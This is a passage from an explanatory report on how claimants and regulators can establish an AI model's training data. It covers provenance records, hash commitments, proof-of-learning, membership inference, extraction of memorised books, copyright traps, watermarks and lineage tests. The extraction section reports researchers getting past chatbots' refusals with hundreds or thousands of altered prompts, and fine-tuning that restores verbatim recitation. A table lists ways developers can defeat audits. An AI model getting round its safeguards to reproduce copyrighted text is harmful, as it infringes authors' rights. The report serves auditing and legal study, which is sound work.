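All three are milder than the American presumption about goods from Xinjiang, because they apply only if the claimant has some initial evidence or the developer has failed to disclose something. They would help a novelist whose text a chatbot can summarise in detail. They would do little for a woman in A, because she can't tell from using a model that only compares faces whether her picture was in its training data. Her complaint is also about privacy, while these presumptions are about copyright.

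### How data loses its history

Even an honest developer may not know where its data came from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document recording who collected it, how, and whether the people concerned had consented. Many datasets have no such document. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, with licence error rates above 50%.

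Photographs of faces have passed through especially long chains of sharing. People posted pictures on Flickr, some under licences that let others reuse them. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a collection of links to about 100 million photos and videos. Researchers at the University of Washington used it to build MegaFace, a set of more than four million photographs of about 672,000 people, and shared it with companies that were developing face recognition. Each recipient could point to a licence from the photographer, but the people in the pictures had often not consented.

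A complete chain of records doesn't guarantee a remedy either. IBM made another face dataset from the same Yahoo collection, and Amazon and Microsoft downloaded it. Illinois residents knew both companies had the photographs and sued them under their state's biometric privacy law. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for the companies because the relevant conduct hadn't taken place primarily in Illinois.

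LAION, a German non-profit, compiled links to almost six billion captioned images, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on part of the collection. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the copyright exception for scientific research covered LAION's copying of a photographer's picture. A company that downloads the same pictures to train a commercial model makes new copies and needs its own legal basis, but a buyer who sees only the name of a respectable research dataset may not think to ask whether the company had one.

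Records can also have gaps when one company modifies another's model. Under the EU's template, the company only has to name the original model and describe the data it added. If the original developer never published a summary, the public summaries won't show where the original model's training data came from.

### Committing to a dataset in advance

Developers can also create records that are hard to alter afterwards. They do this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one pixel of a photograph gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the company in B had four million photographs, the method would work like this:

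1. Before training, it hashes every photograph. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until, after 22 rounds, only one hash remains.
2. It publishes that last hash, which fixes the whole collection without revealing any picture.
3. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. It also logs which photographs it used since the last checkpoint, and in what order.
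4. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, gets the photographs for them and checks these against the published hash.
5. The verifier repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the company's next checkpoints.

If the company had secretly added other photographs, the verifier's weights would differ from the company's. To show that one photograph belongs to the collection, the company needs to reveal only the picture and 22 hashes, which total about 700 bytes.

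Jia and colleagues described replay in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. Their verifier repeats the training steps in which the weights changed most. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud applied replay to the data itself in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They also added a check that takes less computation. A model briefly does better on examples it has just been trained on, so if a checkpoint does no better on the logged data than on other data, the log is probably false.

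Replaying all the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose the developer that spent $100 million divides its training into 1,000 equal intervals, and the verifier repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, for about $2 million. The verifier has an 88% chance of picking at least one interval with undeclared data if there are 100 of them, but a 2% chance if there is only one. The pirated books in the earlier example made up 0.1% of the text, so they would fit into a single interval.

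Another problem is that different chips may round the same calculation differently, so the verifier has to tolerate slight mismatches, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi and colleagues showed that the developer can replace a disputed item in the log with others that would have moved the weights almost identically, then deny having used it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed the rounding problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) and reproduced training exactly on different types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million weights.

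A cryptographic proof of training lets a developer show that a model's weights result from training on the committed dataset, without the verifier having to see the data or repeat the training. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system, Kaizen, in 2024. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, however long the training had lasted. But producing it took 15 minutes for each training step, on a network with only 10 million weights that learned from 16 examples at a time. At that speed, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove, and leading language models are thousands of times larger than that network. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both the verification of training data and proof of learning as unsolved.

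### Proof of use without proof of permission

If the company in B had followed all five steps honestly and the verifier had found no mismatch, that would be good evidence that the company trained the model on those four million photographs and no others. It would not show whether the people in them had consented, because a hash can be computed for a stolen photograph as well as a licensed one.

To prove that it obtained the photographs lawfully, the company would have to attach another record to each one, such as a dated consent form, and include that record in the hash. Someone would then have to check that the signatures came from the people pictured. A developer that paid 5,000 people to sit for photographs could do this, but one that copied billions of web pages could not, because it never dealt with the people who wrote them.

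A published commitment could help the woman in A only if the company also released the list of individual hashes. She could then hash her own photograph and look for a match. She would probably find none even if the company had used the photograph, because a match requires the exact file the company hashed. Social networks usually compress pictures on upload, and the company may also have resized them.

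Replay also requires the developer to keep its training data, while data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Regulators could reconcile these requirements by having an independent custodian hold the dataset for a fixed period and barring its use for further training. If the dataset contained unlawfully collected photographs, they would be stored for longer against the wishes of the people in them.

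## What can tests on a finished model prove about its training data?

Even without records, an inspector in C can feed inputs into the shops' copy of the model and check the outputs for signs that a particular item was in the training data. Researchers have developed most of these tests on language models, and some don't work on a model that only compares faces.

### Comparing the model's error with a reference

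Models usually make smaller errors on their training examples than on similar new material. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested the method on models trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and showed that an outsider could sometimes identify the training records.

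A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on an article, called the loss, is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A low loss alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the article, because a press release full of stock phrases is easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on it. The tester therefore needs a reference, an estimate of how well a similar model would predict the article without having trained on it.

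The strongest method tests one article like this:

1. The tester trains many reference models that resemble the target, about half of them on data that includes the article and half on data that leaves it out.
2. The tester measures every reference model's loss on the article, which gives one range of losses for each half.
3. The tester measures the target's loss and compares it with both ranges:

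score = likelihood of this loss with the article in training ÷ likelihood without it

A score above a chosen threshold counts as a hit. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to try this, the largest with about a billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each target. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

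Under realistic conditions the test's best AUC was 0.699, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. The test worked better when the model trained on the same data repeatedly, with an AUC of 0.797 after ten passes in one experiment, but developers of large models commonly make only one pass. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, 287 had not been in the training data.

An outsider could not afford to train 128 copies of a leading commercial model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured what a nearly perfect reference model would achieve. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and methods. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the smallest OLMo 2 model's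 main training with the chosen documents included. The institute's own run, otherwise identical, served as the reference.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of unused documents, the test caught 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in the model's training data. A refined score caught 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised that to 31.4%. Repetition made a large difference, and the test began to catch most scientific papers once they had appeared between four and eight times. Methods that used no reference model did little better than guessing.

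*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for detecting training data on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. One of the two methods that reached it compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text.

Fine-tuned models are easier to test because the original model provides a baseline. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares the two models on the words the fine-tuned one predicts wrongly. It requires no further training, only token probabilities and the original model or a similar public one. If a hospital had fine-tuned a public model on patient records, an investigator could run this test with little computation.

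### How much does one hit prove?

Suppose someone tests 20,000 articles with a method that flags 5% of the items that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't. These rates are close to the simplest result on OLMo 2.

| Articles in the training data | Correct hits | False hits | Chance that a given hit is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (50%) | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 200 (1%) | 10 | 198 | 5% |

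How much a hit proves depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the developer used the work. If internal messages show that a developer downloaded a library containing a novel, a hit greatly strengthens the case that it used the book. If the novelist has only a suspicion, the developer very probably never used the book, even after a hit. A miss proves almost nothing in either case, since it would lower a 50% probability of use only to 49%.

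For faces, the most relevant evidence is a 2020 study, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, which tested how often ArcFace, an open-source system, could pick a person out of more than a million other pictures. ArcFace succeeded 79.71% of the time for people in its training data and 75.73% for others. The difference is real, but if the woman in A had a 50% chance of being in the company's dataset, one successful match would raise that chance to only about 51%.

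Claimants with many items are in a better position. A newspaper that tests 1,000 articles should expect about 50 hits if the developer used them all and about 10 if it used none. If the articles are independent of one another, chance alone would produce 20 or more hits less than once in 200 tests, so 50 hits would show that the developer used the newspaper's articles, provided the test flags only 1% of unused ones. If it actually flags 5% of unused articles in that newspaper's style, a developer that used none of them should also expect about 50 hits.

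Banaei and colleagues calculate that with their nearly perfect reference, 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting use, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A tester who has only a published copy of the model from before the final stage of training needs 87. Either way, the newspaper would also need comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't use. The developers it is most likely to sue don't publish earlier copies of their models.

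Some methods identify likely training items instead of testing a collection as a whole. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents one that limits the proportion of wrong items on its list. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even an incomplete list gives claimants concrete leads in a copyright dispute. Providing such leads may be the most practical use of these tests. Under the American and French proposals on access to training records and presumed use, a claimant needs only a good-faith belief or some plausible indication to start with, so a test too weak to win a case might still help the claimant get access to the developer's records.

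### Why outsiders can't confirm the 1%

The false positive rate is the chance that the test would flag an article if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it properly would require retraining the model without the article many times. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that outsiders know neither the rest of the training data nor the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford the retraining even if they did. They conclude that no membership test on ordinary data can give convincing proof against a commercial model.

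Testers have tried to estimate the rate in other ways, most commonly by running the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which it can't have used. But newer articles mention newer events and people, so a model may predict them less accurately whether or not it was trained on the older ones. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the used and unused texts in *OLMo-Detect*, the AUC moved by as much as 0.42.

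Another approach tests whether the published text is more predictable to a model than versions the author could have published but didn't. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random, and that Leo Osborne was as likely to come up as Harry Potter. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, after removing every excerpt from the novels. The real text would still be more predictable to the model than the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, summaries and fan pages about Harry Potter, so the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

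Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. After they inserted some scientific papers into a model's training data, the model also became better at predicting other papers it had not been trained on. This general improvement was almost twice the extra gain from training on a particular paper.

Copies also limit what these tests can prove. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score can't show that a model trained on one exact record, because the model may have trained on a close variant. For example, a news agency's story may appear on fifty websites, and a developer may have had permission to copy it from one of them. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, described how a defendant could challenge such a test in court by showing the judge that it also flags similar items the developer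 never used.

The objection is strongest against a claim about a single item. Courts accept plenty of evidence with an uncertain error rate, and a newspaper with several hundred hits could argue that even a pessimistic estimate of the rate doesn't explain them. Still, a developer's lawyer would find it easy to attack any case that depended on membership scores alone. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge in *Bartz* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of how the model behaved.

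### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Extraction avoids most of this argument. If a model outputs several pages of a novel word for word, coincidence is not a credible explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula for the risk of error:

false positive rate ≈ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible answers

A long and unusual passage has so many plausible alternatives that a model is very unlikely to produce it by luck, even in a few hundred attempts. This helps to explain why 176 identical prompts for one song did not defeat GEMA's evidence against Suno. A lucky match is more likely if the prompt contains much of the answer, because that leaves fewer plausible ways to continue.

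Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% would only just reach it.

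Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel, and passages that it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 91%. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. But for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, passages that it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered only 0.38% of the text. Meta had trained the model on Books3, a pirated collection that contained both novels.

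Cooper and colleagues also ran the procedure on books published after Meta had finished collecting data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found nothing above the threshold. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short passages from one of them. They were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model could have learned elsewhere. Long passages that exist only in the book are therefore stronger evidence for a claimant.

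Commercial chatbots usually show only their answers, and their makers train them not to recite books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four of these chatbots the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, so all four models are now old.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Altered prompts needed to get past its safeguards |
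|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These are the best results for an exceptionally famous book, and most other attempts recovered no more than 10%. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter.

A model's refusal to reproduce a text doesn't show that the text is absent from its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models began to reproduce books by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of the text. GPT-4o's longest verbatim run was 26 words before fine-tuning, and some runs exceeded 460 words afterwards. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked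 about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories did not. The fine-tuning probably gave access to text already in the weights.

Extraction works for very few items, though. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 training texts that their membership test had correctly ranked highest, and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. They estimated that the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Extraction is most likely to work for famous books, which appear many times in the training data, and is unlikely to help a little-known photographer or an ordinary person.

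### Evidence planted before anyone copies it

Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers prepare for future disputes by hiding a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities, in each article. If a publisher accuses a developer only when its model gives the real number a lower loss than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need a model trained without the article for comparison, because a model that never saw the article would not systematically favour a number chosen at random. The number should also mean nothing to readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

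Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried something similar in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They inserted invented sentences, known as copyright traps, into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. They detected longer traps repeated many times with an AUC of 0.75, but the rest were harder to detect.

Repeated traps are vulnerable because developers routinely delete repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying each copy slightly so that ordinary clean-up misses it. A website can hide the traps from human readers while leaving them visible to crawlers. A developer who knows about the traps can probably still remove them.

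Watermarking spreads the signal through the whole text. Software uses a secret key to choose a set of favoured words, then writes or rewrites the text so that they appear slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text also uses those words more often, which the owner can detect by counting them in its answers. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a detection rate of 73.4% with false positives held to 1%, for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% of its training data marked. If the owner thought there was a 50% chance that the model was trained on the marked text, a positive result would raise it to about 99%. It would raise a 1% chance to about 43%.

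The 10% requirement is hard to meet for a large model. In the earlier example of a developer with 10 trillion tokens, the owner would have to supply a trillion marked tokens, a hundred times as many as in all the pirated books. A small specialist model, or one fine-tuned on a single company's documents, is a much more realistic target.

All these methods require preparation before collection. The social network in A could mark the pictures people upload from now on, but not the photographs the company has already copied.

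### Tracing one model to another

If a claimant has already shown that one model is tainted, a lineage test can show whether a second model descends from it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test, which relies on fine-tuning usually changing a model only a little. The tester sends the same random prompts to both models and to several unrelated ones. If, for example, the suspect gives the same answer as the supposed parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts, and no unrelated model matches the parent on more than 150, descent is the best explanation. No fixed percentage proves descent, because agreement depends on how heavily someone has modified the model.

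A regulator in C could adapt this to faces by running the same pairs of photographs through the shops' version and the company's original, then comparing the match scores with those from other vendors' models. This would help enforce an order covering everything derived from a tainted model, because a shop couldn't evade the order by renaming the file and training the model a little further.

Liu and colleagues found that models from three companies had memorised the same books in largely the same places, which suggests that similar training data can also make models behave alike. A fair comparison should therefore include unrelated models that probably learned from the same sources. The test may also miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because that model never started from the parent's weights. This limits the test's use in the American dispute over distillation.

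### What a tester needs, and what a developer can do about it

None of these tests requires inspecting the weights directly, though several need token probabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can calculate these probabilities, but a model's host can withhold them.

| Test | What the tester needs | How a developer can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and a close reference model | Withhold the probabilities, or rewrite the data before training |
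| Extraction | Answers only, though token probabilities make it more precise | Remove duplicates before training, or filter the answers |
| Copyright traps | Token probabilities for the planted text | Find and delete the traps |
| Watermarked data | Answers only, if the tester counts favoured words | Rewrite the data before training |
| Lineage test | Answers from both models | Modify the model heavily |

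Hosting a model thus makes it easier for a court to control but harder for a claimant to test. A judge could solve the testing problem by ordering the host to supply token probabilities for the disputed works, which would reveal much less about the company's business than a search of its training data.

Paraphrasing the training data is the most troublesome defence because the model can still benefit from the material. Ertan and colleagues used AI models to paraphrase training texts, fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the results, and ran nine membership tests against it. The tests became much less accurate, although some signal remained in certain settings. A developer could paraphrase data to hide copying, but could also do it for a legitimate reason, such as removing personal details, so paraphrased data isn't proof of bad faith.

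A developer accused of using a dataset can't clear itself with these tests either. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical methods can usually show only that certain data was used in training. Showing that it was absent takes something like the proofs of training described earlier, which a developer has to prepare during training.

### Who collected the item, and was it lawful?

Suppose a test proved that the woman's photograph was in the company's dataset. The company might have scraped it from her page in breach of the social network's rules. It might have bought it from a broker, who got it from a photographer with a signed consent form, or downloaded it from a research collection whose compilers had a legal exception that the company lacked. In each case, training on the same file would have the same effect on the weights.

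These tests also can't detect the distinction that decided *Bartz*, between pirated books and books the developer bought and scanned. A model that recites a novel could have learned it from either kind of copy, and Anthropic collected both. To narrow down the source, Liu and colleagues searched more than eight trillion tokens of web pages for the passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear there, while 80 of the 81 books were in one of two pirate collections. This is good circumstantial evidence that the developers used complete books instead of excerpts on the web, but it doesn't show whether they paid for them.

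A planted marker can narrow the search. If a publisher put a different random number in each customer's copy, a hit would point to one copy, and the publisher could look up who bought it. The publisher still wouldn't know whether that customer had passed the file on, or in which country someone had added it to a training set. The photographs from A carry no such marker, so the inspector would have to go back to looking for records.
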